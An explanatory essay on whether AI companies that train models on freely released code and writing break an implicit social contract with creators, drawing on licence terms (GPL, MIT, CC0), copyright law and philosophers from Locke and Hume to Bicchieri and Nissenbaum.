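# Does training generative AI on freely released code and writing break an implicit social contract with creators?

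## What understanding is AI training said to have broken?

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or sound after learning patterns from very large collections of existing work. Much of that work is freely released, meaning that its creators put it where anyone can read it at no charge. Programmers have published everything from small utilities to entire operating systems this way, and writers have published encyclopaedia articles, tutorials, forum answers and essays. Some attached a licence, which gives others permission to reuse the work on stated conditions, such as naming the author, but many did not.

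Some of these authors now say that AI companies have broken an implicit social contract, an unwritten understanding of what people who release work and people who use it owe each other. Some people in the AI industry reply that the understanding was that anything on the open web was available for general reuse. A few authors think there was never a contract. The disagreement is partly about history, since nobody wrote the terms down, and partly about ethics. It is also partly due to the vagueness of the word "released", which covers at least four arrangements that differ greatly in what creators permit and what they ask for.

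### Four kinds of release

GNU Readline is a library, which is code that programmers build into their own programs. It lets people edit the line they are typing and call back earlier lines. Its developers released it under a share-alike licence, the GPL. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (2007) lets anyone run such a program, change it and sell copies of it. Anyone who passes copies on must keep the notices, supply the source code (the form in which programmers read and edit a program) and license the whole of any modified version on the same terms. Programmers call this last condition copyleft. It does not apply to copies that stay private, or when people use a program over a network without receiving a copy.

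The purpose was openly strategic. In the GNU Project's *Why you shouldn't use the Lesser GPL for your next library*, the group behind Readline explains that nothing equivalent was generally available, so restricting it to free programs gave free-software developers an advantage over proprietary ones. At least one application is free software today because its developers needed Readline. The same group gave its C library, which had plenty of substitutes, a weaker licence that lets proprietary programs use the code. It required sharing back only where it thought developers would accept that condition to get code they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

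A credit-only licence requires much less of the user. Tailwind CSS, a popular library for styling web pages, is available under the MIT licence, the best-known permissive licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense or sell the software, on the one condition that they include the copyright and permission notices in "all copies or substantial portions" of it. A company can therefore put Tailwind inside a closed commercial product if it includes those notices.

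Authors who want to ask for even less can dedicate their work to the public domain, usually with CC0, a legal text from the nonprofit Creative Commons, which also writes standard licences for text, images and music. Creative Commons applies CC0 to the text of its own licences, so anyone may copy and adapt them without credit. Under the CC0 legal code, the author gives up all copyright "for any purpose whatsoever", including commercial purposes, without expecting compensation. One reason it lists for doing this is to gain reputation through other people's use of the work, so an author who formally asks for nothing may still hope for recognition.

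A blog essay with no licence is still restricted by copyright, though readers tend to assume that a page with no terms can be used freely. Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source* explains that writing and code alike are under exclusive copyright by default, and that other people who copy, distribute or modify the work run a legal risk. Choose License's *No License* adds two qualifications. A website's terms of service may grant some rights (people who publish code openly on GitHub, the main site for sharing it, let other users view it and make their own copy there), and copyright law has exceptions that need nobody's permission. Otherwise, the essayist has let people read the work but has given no written permission for anything else. The essayist has also made no written requests of readers, which leaves a lot of room to argue about what was implied.

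### How public work becomes a model

Developers of language models begin with the web. The nonprofit Common Crawl regularly archives billions of web pages, and developers add more carefully chosen sources such as GitHub code and digitised books (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). They then discard most of the raw material. For Olmo 3, a model with unusually open documentation, the developers took 104 Common Crawl archives from mid-2013 to late 2024, and their rule-based filters removed 76% of the pool (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The remaining text could easily include a post written in 2014 for a few dozen readers.

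The remaining data is still enormous. FineWeb, one cleaned collection of web text, has more than 18.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that figure and also uses a collection of 783 gigabytes of code in 86 programming languages.

Developers often sort code by licence. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a mixture of code that its developers crawled from GitHub and an existing collection limited to permissively licensed projects. For the small model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers used about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web, and admitted only permissively licensed code. Tailwind could be included in that mixture, but Readline could not. These projects filter web pages by criteria such as language, web address and quality. *OPEN-1B* calls all of its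 sources permissively licensed, including the web collections, but that label can only describe the terms on which the compilers offer their datasets, because compilers cannot grant permissions that the pages' writers never gave.

Developers can select code by its licence and still remove the notice that the licence asks people to keep. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes starting from permissively licensed projects and then stripping the licence headers during routine cleaning. These headers are the blocks of text at the top of files that typically name the copyright holder and the terms, and developers cut them because repeated boilerplate teaches a model very little. Whether a cleaned file on a developer's server is a "copy" under the MIT condition is a question for lawyers, but in practice the one thing the programmer asked people to keep is removed before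 training.

During training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) very slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. If a trained model is given "import numpy as", a common opening in Python code, it will put nearly all its probability on "np", because so many programmers have written exactly that. None of them could sensibly claim credit for it. Much of what a model learns is similarly an average over many people's habits.

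Training produces a file of numbers that nobody can browse as a set of documents and that doesn't record which author contributed what. The model can still reproduce some passages closely, which researchers call memorisation. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over this, alleging that certain prompts lead ChatGPT to reproduce the newspaper's articles almost identically. With retrieval, by contrast, the system fetches documents when someone asks a question, so it can name and link to them. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just looked the page up, rather than drawn the citation from its training.

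Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a particular work. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that a developer may publish a model's parameters for anyone to download without releasing the training data. Readline's authors may have strong suspicions about a given commercial model but be unable to confirm them.

### Two accounts of the unwritten terms

The best-known statement of the industry's side came from Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024. His interviewer asked whether AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP", according to the transcript in HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Chief Says It's OK To Scrape And Steal Content*. Suleyman granted that this was "a very fair argument", then said that under a "social contract" going back to the 1990s, material on the open web counted as fair use. He called such content "freeware" that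 anyone was free to copy or use to make something new. His one exception was content whose publisher had explicitly refused all crawling except for search indexing, which he considered a "gray area" that the courts would have to settle. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024) also records this exception.

Suleyman's remark mixes a legal claim with what can be read as a claim about custom. Fair use is a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Courts decide whether it applies to a particular use, and no unwritten contract can grant it, an objection that heise online's *Head of Microsoft AI considers content on the internet to be "freeware"* takes from the technology site The Verge. "Freeware" is also an odd word for web content, since it normally means a finished program that costs nothing and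 that users often have no right to alter. The claim about custom has some basis, because people have quoted, saved, indexed and remixed web pages for three decades, mostly without asking and mostly without anyone minding. The harder question for him is whether a custom that grew up around readers and search engines extends to AI training, which hardly anyone had in mind.

Creative Commons gave the rival account in an April 2025 essay. It wrote that its licences have always had a legal side, which sets out what people may do, and a social side. Putting the icon on a work signals that "we are in this together" and brings with it a social agreement "anchored in reciprocity", which means giving something back to the people or the shared stock from which one has benefited. The essay says that people share photographs of ptarmigans or write about Huldufólk, the hidden people of Icelandic folklore,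 to share knowledge, not to get rich or famous. On this account, contributors lose heart when companies absorb their work without disclosure or credit and send so many crawlers that websites slow down for human visitors.

Creative Commons asks for something looser in return than the word "contract" suggests. It wrote that there had never been a mandatory one-to-one exchange between each person and the commons, and that there should not be. Instead, it said that those who benefit and are able to give back should do so in whatever way suits the case. It suggested letting people signal their preferences about AI training, giving credit "when possible", supporting the infrastructure, building datasets together, and putting model parameters into the commons. It also said that the essay was not about policy or laws. This looseness makes the claim more plausible, since hardly anyone would deny that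 a rich beneficiary ought to give something back, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the duty, because what they owe is not fixed.

Both speakers had a stake. Microsoft was already defending lawsuits over training data when Suleyman spoke, and Creative Commons has an interest in people continuing to use its licences. Suleyman was talking about the open web, most of which has no open licence, while Creative Commons was talking mainly about works with its icons on them. Suleyman's description fits a CC0 text well, an MIT library fairly well and Readline badly. For the unlicensed essay, it is a guess about what the writer meant by not choosing a licence. The reciprocity account is strongest where the licence already requires sharing back, and weakest for CC0, because creators who use it give up any claim to a return.

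Other writers take a middle position or reject the idea of a social contract. Eve, a professor of literature, technology and publishing, answered Suleyman within about a week. He took the share-alike licence on Wikipedia's text as a strong indication that models trained on it should release material under the same terms, though he allowed that this does not rule out fair use. He also conceded that advocates of open licensing had wanted people to use their work in unexpected ways. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls the social contract "imaginary". He does not mind AI crawlers on his site as long as they do not overwhelm it. He would like credit for ideas that originate with him, but he regards this as a wish rather than a term of any agreement, because in his view sharing is not transactional.

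### Credit, sharing back and visitors

Three complaints tend to arrive in a single bundle, and they need separate treatment.

One complaint is that authors lose credit, because a model learns from their work and its answers do not name them. Anna Tumadóttir, chief executive of Creative Commons, told Willige, in *What is Creative Commons*, that attribution is the "core tenet" of its licences, which now cover more than 2.5 billion works. Another complaint is that companies do not share back. A company takes in code or text released on condition that adaptations stay open, then keeps the resulting model, and whatever people produce with it, closed. Either loss can happen without the other, since a company could publish its model for anyone to use without naming a single author, or name thousands of authors and share nothing.

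The third complaint comes mainly from publishers and concerns visitors to their sites. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* recounts that when Google began indexing news sites, publishers gave it free listings and received readers in exchange. This is probably the clearest case of an unwritten bargain on the web. *The Context of Scraping Control*, a paper for a workshop on internet standards, describes it as having developed without deliberate deal-making. In Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), a company vice-president wrote that the open web rested on an "implicit value exchange" between publishers and the services that helped people find their pages, and that this model does not carry over cleanly to conversational answers. The post announced a marketplace in which AI companies pay publishers,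 so Microsoft had a commercial interest in this view, but the view is still far from treating web content as "freeware".

The same worry exists in software. Danjou (2026), in *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death*, describes the deal as "I share my code, you engage with it", where engaging means reading the documentation, reporting bugs, contributing fixes and sponsoring the project. He cites Tailwind, whose creator reports that visits to its documentation are down 40% even as more people use the library. Danjou has worked on open-source projects for over twenty years, and his version of the deal is a believable account of what kept maintainers going. But it groups recognition, contributions, traffic and income together, and an AI company might damage one of these without affecting the others.

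Credit and sharing back are the main subject here because authors asked for them in their licences and because they bear directly on training. Whether authors get visitors depends more on how a company's chatbot answers questions after training. A chatbot can fetch an essay, summarise it, name the author and link to the page, and the reader may still never click, which leaves the author with full credit but no visitor. Not every author wants visitors. Downes carries no advertising, so the traffic Google sends him only costs him money.

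### Breaking a law, a licence or an understanding

People who say that AI training "breaks the rules" may mean any of three kinds of rule. One is copyright law, and whether training infringes it has no single answer. The US Copyright Office concluded that fair use in AI training must be analysed case by case, on the facts, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. The office also took the view that deleting the data after training does not affect whether copying it was an infringement, according to another law firm's summary, Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Eve expects European courts to reach different results from American ones. Programmers have brought fewer copyright cases over AI training than musicians, journalists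 or artists, and Asay, in *Artificial Code*, attributes this to open-source software, which gave AI developers a huge stock of low-risk training material.

A licence grants permission, so its conditions matter only for uses that need permission. Creative Commons says in the notes to its legal texts that the licence does not regulate a use that an exception to copyright already allows. The GPL likewise acknowledges fair use. So if a court finds that training on Readline was fair use, the company that trained on it has broken neither the law nor the licence, even if it ignored every condition that Readline's developers set. The developers could still say that the company knew what they had asked for.

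Unwritten understandings can be broken without legal consequence. Many websites keep a file, robots.txt, that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and well-behaved crawlers have traditionally complied. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had ignored these instructions and so had violated a US law against getting around technical locks. The court rejected that claim because a crawler can get past robots.txt without doing anything "other than impertinently disregarding the request". The word "impertinently" suggests a breach of custom, which that statute does not cover. Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* (2025) stresses that the ruling applies only to that statute.

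An author may also welcome copying that infringes copyright. For example, a programmer who copies a function from an unlicensed project may well be infringing, but the project's author will probably be delighted if the programmer thanks them by name and sends back a bug fix.

Scientific data offers a purer case. CC0 does not legally require anyone who uses a dataset to cite its source, but Creative Commons writes in *No Rights Reserved*, its page about the tool, that CC0 "does not affect the ethical norms for attribution" in research. A researcher who publishes results from somebody else's CC0 dataset without naming the source breaks no law or licence. Her colleagues will still rightly think badly of her, because her profession teaches its members to cite and expects it of them. It is much less clear that programmers, bloggers and AI companies ever shared a custom, or that one could bind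 a company that never agreed to it.

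## When does an unwritten understanding bind anyone?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about duties people never agreed to, mostly to explain why people should obey governments they didn't choose. Their theories can also be tested on a smaller case. Suppose a programmer publishes a library for reading dates under the MIT licence, which requires only that copies keep its notices. Over the years, a few dozen strangers send her fixes. An AI company then downloads the library along with millions of other projects, removes the notices while cleaning the data, and trains a commercial model whose parameters it keeps private. The model writes good date-reading code, and its users never learn her name.

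She objects that the company gave her no credit and nothing in return. Her licence requires credit only in the narrow sense of keeping a notice, and it requires nothing in return. If the company owed her more than that, the duty must have come from something other than the licence.

### Consent without a signature

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that only a person's own consent can put them under a government. He explained governments' authority over the many people who had never expressed consent by saying that they had consented tacitly. In his view, anyone who uses part of a country's territory agrees to obey its laws, whether they own an estate, take lodgings for a week or travel along the highway. Whoever acquires land there must take it "with the condition it is under".

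This fits the written part of the example well. The library came with a condition, and the company took the library though it was free not to, so a follower of Locke could treat that as agreeing to the condition. But the argument applies only to conditions that came with the library, not to any private hope the programmer had that commercial users would sponsor the project.

Locke also put two limits on tacit consent that bear on training. First, he held that the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who sells his land is free to leave. By that rule, a company that installs the library is released from its obligation when it removes it. But a company that trains on the library can delete its copy and go on profiting from what the model learned, so the enjoyment continues, and arguably the obligation does too. The second limit favours the company. Locke held that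 living quietly under a country's laws does not make a foreigner a member of that society, because membership requires an express promise. By the same reasoning, using open-source code does not make a company a member of the open-source community or bind it to whatever members owe one another.

David Hume thought most of this consent was imaginary. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued that people can consent tacitly only when they believe the matter depends on their choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real option of leaving his country. To say he consents by staying, Hume wrote, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The one fairly good case of tacit consent Hume allowed was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and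 laws.

The company is much more like the foreigner than the peasant. It could have left the library out or paid someone to write a replacement, and the licence was in the project's folder. Perhaps no employee opened that file, but a company that sorts code by licence can hardly claim not to know what the MIT licence requires. The comparison doesn't hold for unwritten terms, since the foreigner knows the laws beforehand.

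Hume's test is just as much a problem for the industry. Mustafa Suleyman's version of the social contract treats publication as a kind of tacit consent to copying. But a programmer who released her library in 2012 had almost certainly never thought about language models and could not have believed that training them depended on her choice. By Hume's standard, her silence wasn't consent to training. An AI company would do better to rely on her licence, which expressly grants very broad permission, than on her silence.

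Hume had a deeper objection, which applies even where people have promised. If we obey the government because we promised to, we still need a reason to keep promises. The only good one, he thought, is that society could not function if people broke them. But society could not function without government either, so the same reason justifies obedience directly, whether or not anyone promised. In the library case, this suggests that looking for the moment when the company agreed to something may be a waste of time. If there is a good reason for AI companies to credit programmers, it probably lies in what would happen to the sharing of code if nobody gave credit, and that reason would apply even to a company that had agreed to nothing.

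### Rowing together

Hume had already described how people can hold one another to a rule without promising anything. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, two men row a boat without having promised each other to do so. Each pulls his oar because the other does, and each can see that they share an interest in continuing. Hume called this a convention, and he thought that languages, money and the rules of property all developed this way, slowly, as people repeatedly experienced the inconvenience of breaking them. *Of the obligation of promises* argues that promising is itself one of these practices, and that a promise would not be intelligible until human conventions had established it.

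If Hume is right, contracts themselves depend on unwritten understandings, so the programmer's claim is no weaker just because nobody signed anything. Other parts of his account help her less. The rowers need each other, whereas the company gets the library whether or not it contributes anything. Conventions also take time to form. Programmers have had decades to work out what they expect of people who copy a file into another program, but large-scale training on public code is only a few years old.

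The American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into an exact definition in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces. Lewis was interested in situations that people face repeatedly and in which they want to coordinate, such as choosing a side of the road. A regularity in how a population behaves in such a situation is a convention if the following facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

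- Everyone conforms to the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
- There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it.

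Lewis then relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. Many programming conventions fit it. For example, programmers usually put the licence in a file called LICENSE in the project's top folder. Another name would have worked as well, but nobody gains by being the only one to use it.

Giving something back does not fit Lewis's definition of a convention. Suppose every other company that profits from open-source libraries helps pay for their upkeep. The AI company might still prefer to keep its own money while the others carry on paying, and Lewis's fourth clause rules out that preference. The company and the programmer face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to the choice of which side of the road to drive on. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

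Some philosophers think that conventions can arise there too. The encyclopedia recounts the economist Robert Sugden's example of two academics who exchange houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but each may come to look after the house properly as long as the other does. Programmers who work on the same projects for years are in a similar position. The AI company and the date library's author are not, because the company deals with her only once, through a crawler, and she has nothing of the company's to neglect in return. Her main way to retaliate is to stop publishing, which would also hurt all her other users.

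Even a real convention may not create a duty. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms because someone who conforms does what other people expect and want, and also what they themselves prefer. Other things being equal, he thought, people ought to act in ways that do both. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency to acquire moral force isn't the same as having it. The second of Lewis's reasons also may not apply to the AI company, since giving back may satisfy the programmer's preferences but not the company's.

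### What people expect of one another

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, designed her theory for conflicts between self-interest and cooperation. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by people's beliefs and preferences rather than by their behaviour alone. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough other people expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people must also believe that those who expect them to follow the rule might reward or punish them.

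In her model, a norm changes what people want. A narrowly selfish player of the prisoner's dilemma most wants to cheat a partner who cooperates. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation most wants both players to cooperate, and would rather they both cheat than be the only one cheating. For both types of player, the worst outcome is to cooperate while the other cheats. This is a fairly believable description of a programmer who gladly keeps other people's notices but would feel foolish if she learned that nobody else did.

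A norm holds for a particular population and a particular type of situation. "Keep the author's notice" is probably a norm among programmers who copy one another's code into their own projects. Whether it extends to training depends on whether training is the same type of situation. Bicchieri thinks people usually answer such questions without deliberating, by comparing what is in front of them with situations they remember. An engineer who opens the date library to use it will think of licences and notices, but an engineer cleaning that file along with a hundred million others will think of duplicates and boilerplate, and may delete the notice without feeling that any norm is at stake.

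Bicchieri notes that when people can hide what they do, anyone who follows a norm only for fear of sanctions will stop, and that a population can keep endorsing a norm in public while many of its members ignore it in private. She suspects that such norms can last a long time but collapse quickly once the extent of the violations becomes public. Outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training data, so a norm about training would be fragile in the same way.

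Her theory also lets researchers test whether a norm exists by asking people what they expect. They have to ask carefully, because people are often wrong about what others think. In the early 1970s, all the landlords researchers interviewed in Oregon were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Programmers could similarly overestimate or underestimate how many of their colleagues care about credit.

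The theory does not supply a reason to condemn the company. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri writes that the rights and obligations people feel under social norms have "no deeper foundation" than habit and expectation. She also thinks that "nobody else pays their dues" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, although "everybody else did it" is no excuse for breaking a moral one. If AI companies routinely strip notices, each can offer the first excuse. The programmer needs a moral principle that this excuse does not work against, and fairness is the obvious candidate.

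### Taking the benefits and leaving the work

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed such a principle in 1955, and John Rawls developed it in 1964. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) quotes and analyzes both versions. Hart argued that people who restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise gain a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from their doing so. Under this principle, those who benefited owe a duty to the other participants even if they never promised anything.

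According to Rawls, anyone who has accepted the benefits of a just and mutually beneficial scheme of cooperation must also do their part in it, provided three conditions hold. The scheme's advantages must depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, doing their part. Doing one's part must involve some sacrifice or restriction, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without doing it. For instance, if the residents of a town short of water agree not to water their lawns in the evening, a resident who enjoys the resulting good water pressure but waters his lawn anyway is treating the others unfairly.

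Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story in which your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to entertain everybody. Nozick thought you would not have to give up your day, even if you had sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the broadcasts. He argued that people cannot create a debt by giving you something you never asked for, just as someone cannot throw a book into your house and then demand payment.

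Simmons replied that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it. In his example, a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that turns out to make him stronger and cleverer. The man has benefited, but it would be absurd to say that he accepted anything. Simmons suggested that to accept a benefit, a person must have wanted it or made some effort to get it, or at least not have tried to avoid it. His fuller account requires people to take the benefit willingly and knowingly. George Klosko argues that acceptance is not necessary for what he calls presumptive goods, which, as Renzo reports, we can presume to benefit people without asking for their view.

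Nozick's objection applies to people who have benefits thrust upon them. The AI company wrote software to find code like the date library, paid to store it, and filtered out code that it considered worse. The objection therefore doesn't excuse the company, whether or not Klosko's exception applies.

The remaining question is whether there was a scheme with shared burdens. The thirty or forty people who sent fixes to the library did some work, but work alone isn't enough, because Hart's principle concerns restraint that people accept on the understanding that others will accept it too. The MIT licence imposes only one restraint, the duty to keep the notice. Many businesses use MIT-licensed code without contributing code or money, and they have the authors' written permission to do so. An AI company that gives nothing back is behaving like them. If the programmer resents the AI company but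 not the bank that runs her library in its payroll system, she needs to explain how the two differ.

Simmons saw no reason why the rules of a scheme must spell out each person's part in advance, so the lack of a written duty to give back does not settle whether one exists. He also thought it fair that those who receive the largest shares of the benefits should carry the largest shares of the burdens. A company that has drawn on nearly every public library at once might therefore owe more than a bank that uses twelve. But it would owe this mainly to the whole body of people who maintain such code. It benefits so little from any single library that the date library's author, for example, could not bill it individually.

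Her claim about credit is stronger. Everyone who copies her code into a product is supposed to keep her notice, a small burden that other users bear and the company did not. The fairness argument is stronger still for share-alike licences, which come very close to the mutual restraint Hart described. A business that has to share its changes to GNU Readline may be giving away something worth a lot of money, and it can reasonably expect its competitors to do the same.

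### Does copying take anything?

The company might answer that it took nothing, since the library is still there and everyone who used it last year can use it today. Hume's theory of property gives this answer some support. He thought rules of property exist because external goods are scarce and easily change hands. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need such rules, just as people ordinarily don't need them for air and water. Code that anyone can copy without limit seems to be abundant in this way.

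The philosopher M. B. E. Smith made a related objection to fair play, arguing that failing to do your part is unfair only if somebody else loses a benefit as a result. Simmons replied with the case of the lawns. Suppose half the residents could water in the evening without loss of pressure, so the ban is stricter than it needs to be. A resident who quietly waters his lawn harms nobody, but he still takes advantage of neighbours who keep the rule in good faith. Because of the same case, Simmons dropped Rawls's condition that nearly everyone must cooperate. This matters here because open-source software survives with far more users than contributors.

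Simmons seems right about the lawns. In another of his examples, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and then draws water from it at night, in quantities that they will never miss. Fairness seems to bind him even though he never joined the scheme. The date library is different because its MIT licence lets anyone use the code. The licence's one condition is that copies keep the developers' names, and the company removed them. So it's hard to describe the company's use of the code as stealing, but ignoring that condition seems harder to defend.

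Even if the code itself isn't scarce, a maintainer's time is, and so is the attention users can give to the people behind their software. Credit helps direct that attention to the maintainer, which may bring her bug reports, job offers or sponsors. If models that write date-reading code divert the attention elsewhere, training could deprive her of these benefits even though her files are untouched. Whether that happens is a factual question that no theory of property can answer.

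### Gifts and returns

Some programmers think of their code as a gift, and talk of schemes and burdens would puzzle them. Hume counted gratitude to benefactors among the duties that people feel by instinct, before they consider whether it is useful. He grouped it with love of children and pity for the unfortunate, and separated it from promise-keeping, which people learn to value because society needs it. A duty of gratitude would not depend on any agreement.

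Lawrence Becker gave the fullest modern defence of such duties in his book *Reciprocity* (1986). He argued that people are morally obliged to return good for good, in proportion to what they have received. Unlike Nozick, he held that this obligation covers benefits people never requested. The return should suit the relationship and benefit the person who gets it, so leaving cash on the table is the wrong way for a dinner guest to repay a host.

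On Becker's view the company owes the programmer something, even though she gave the library away and asked only for a notice, but it is difficult to work out what. Her library was one among millions and may have improved the model too little to measure, so a proportionate return might be a fraction of a cent. Crediting her by name would suit the relationship better, since programmers commonly thank one another that way. The company could also argue that a useful model is itself a return, at least if she can use it cheaply. She might reply that she never wanted the model and that selling it to her is not a fitting way to thank her.

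People also disagree about when a benefit counts as a gift. Bicchieri observes that norms of reciprocity don't normally apply to bribes, and she describes how far people will go to avoid incurring a debt. Among the Ik, East African hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine, people repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and expect a favour later. Publishing a library doesn't create that pressure to return a favour. It has no particular recipient, and the author often benefits from releasing it, for example when strangers find her bugs. Gratitude is still appropriate, but it is a much looser duty than repaying a friend, and it gives her no right to demand a specific return. The same is true of the reciprocity that Creative Commons asks for.

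### Old settings and new uses

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a way to judge uses that nobody foresaw. She developed her theory of contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with some invasions of privacy, including those that involve information already in public view. A patient tells a doctor about an illness so that the doctor can treat it. If the doctor passes the same facts to the patient's employer, the information moves into a setting with different norms, and the patient has a complaint even if the facts are accurate.

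Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. A new practice that changes any of these in a way that departs from the setting's established norms is suspect at first sight, but not automatically wrong. The next step is to ask whether it serves the setting's values and purposes better or worse than the old practice did.

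Her theory is about personal information, so applying it to a date library stretches it somewhat, but it still helps identify what the complaint is about. The programmer shared her code with anyone who wanted it, on the condition that her notice go with it. The company was an ordinary recipient, since the MIT licence lets strangers and businesses use the code. The condition changed, though, because the code reached the model's users without her name. A blogger who wrote about her divorce for a small circle of readers could object to much more, including who received the essay and what they used it for.

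The second step is less favorable to the programmer. Part of the purpose of sharing code is to save others from rewriting it, and a model that produces working date-reading code for a beginner serves that purpose rather well. If she thinks the purpose was also to build a community whose members know and help one another, she may reach the opposite conclusion. Nissenbaum's method makes that disagreement explicit, but people who disagree about the purpose of sharing code will still disagree about training.

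### What a charge of breach must show

Anyone who accuses AI companies of breaking an implicit social contract has to show that a norm existed, that it covers training, that the companies violated it, and that it bound AI developers. The accusation can fail on any one of these points even if the other three hold.

To show that the norm existed, an accuser needs evidence of what people who released and reused work expected of each other, as in Bicchieri's account of norms. A widespread wish today that companies would behave better isn't enough. The date library's developer has a good case for a norm of keeping credit, which open-source licences have asked for in writing for decades. Her case for a norm of giving back is much weaker, because so many users of permissively licensed code have never given anything back, and few people seem to have thought this was wrong.

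Whether the norm of keeping copyright notices covers training is a harder question, and the answer depends on the norm's purpose. If programmers keep notices so that authors become known for their work, training threatens the same interest as ordinary copying, perhaps more. But an MIT notice also carries the licence terms and a disclaimer of liability. If those were the main reason for keeping it, a norm about copying files has little to do with adjusting a model's parameters.

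Whether the conduct violated the norm depends on details that companies often don't disclose. One company might strip every notice before training. Another might leave the notices in but train a model that rarely reproduces them. A third might publish a searchable list of every project it used. The programmer would have different complaints against each, and it is harder to tell which of them broke the norm when the norm is vague.

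Finally, the norm has to bind companies that never agreed to it and may not belong to the community that follows it. The best argument that it does is fair play, since the companies sought out the work and knew the terms on which other people were using it. Their best reply is that programmers who chose the MIT licence gave everyone permission to use their code. This reply is strong against a programmer who wants money, but weak against one who wants her name kept with her code, because the licence includes that request.

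## What did people ask for when they released their work?

If AI companies broke an understanding with creators, it must have existed before they began training on public work at scale. The best evidence of one is what the main sharing communities wrote down, how their members treated people who ignored it, and what contributors told researchers about why they took part. Two earlier disputes are also useful, because in both of them people found their work used in a way they had never considered when they released it.

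### Free software

Richard Stallman began the GNU Project to write a complete operating system and give it away. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) wrote that the Golden Rule required him to share any program he liked with others who liked it. Anyone could change GNU and pass it on, but they couldn't restrict what the next person did with it, which ruled out proprietary versions. He asked supporters for money, computers and programming time, and hoped manufacturers would contribute too, but he didn't make any of these gifts a condition of using the software.

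He didn't ask for credit either. He listed fame and appreciation among the rewards that had kept good programmers in badly paid jobs at MIT, but he denied that authors have a right to decide how others use their creations. He wrote that such control "really constitutes control over other people's lives". The manifesto offers little support to a programmer who objects to AI training simply because she dislikes what companies do with her code, but more to one who objects that the companies keep the results closed.

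The GPL, first published in 1989, turned the demand for openness into licence terms and also required people to keep copyright notices. Programmers adopted it for different reasons. Stallman thought closed software was wrong, while Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, has said he mainly wanted other people's improvements back. LinuxInsider reported that Benjamin Mako Hill, a board member of the Free Software Foundation, credited the licence's success to a rule under which "everyone gets the same benefits".

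Other expectations were customs that the GPL doesn't require. People were expected to send fixes to the original project, where its maintainers could use them, and projects often kept a file thanking everyone who had helped. Someone who broke the licence could lose the right to distribute the program, but the usual first step was a letter asking them to comply. In its 2007 rationale for a draft of the GPL's third version, the Free Software Foundation said that many members of the community had asked for violators to get a chance to put things right, and that it had added one to the licence. These people seem to have cared more about getting the source code than about punishing anyone.

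### Permissive licences

Programmers who chose permissive licences such as MIT or BSD had less to enforce. Mitchell (2018), in *Copyleft Bust Up*, describes "BSD school hackers" as people who reject the legal arrangements on which software companies build their businesses. Those companies also like permissive licences, but they accept the hackers' insistence on openness only until it affects the products they sell. The two groups have shared licence terms for decades while wanting quite different things, so the terms are poor evidence of any further understanding between them.

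These licences required only credit, but programmers who thought a notice in a file was reasonable could still find a more prominent form of credit excessive. The original BSD licence made anyone who advertised a product's use of the software acknowledge the university in the advertisement. Other projects copied the clause and substituted their own names, so an advertisement for a large system could in principle need dozens of acknowledgements. Berkeley dropped the requirement in 1999. Smith (2007) still used it as his example of an "obnoxious" term in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, a post for the Free Software Foundation.

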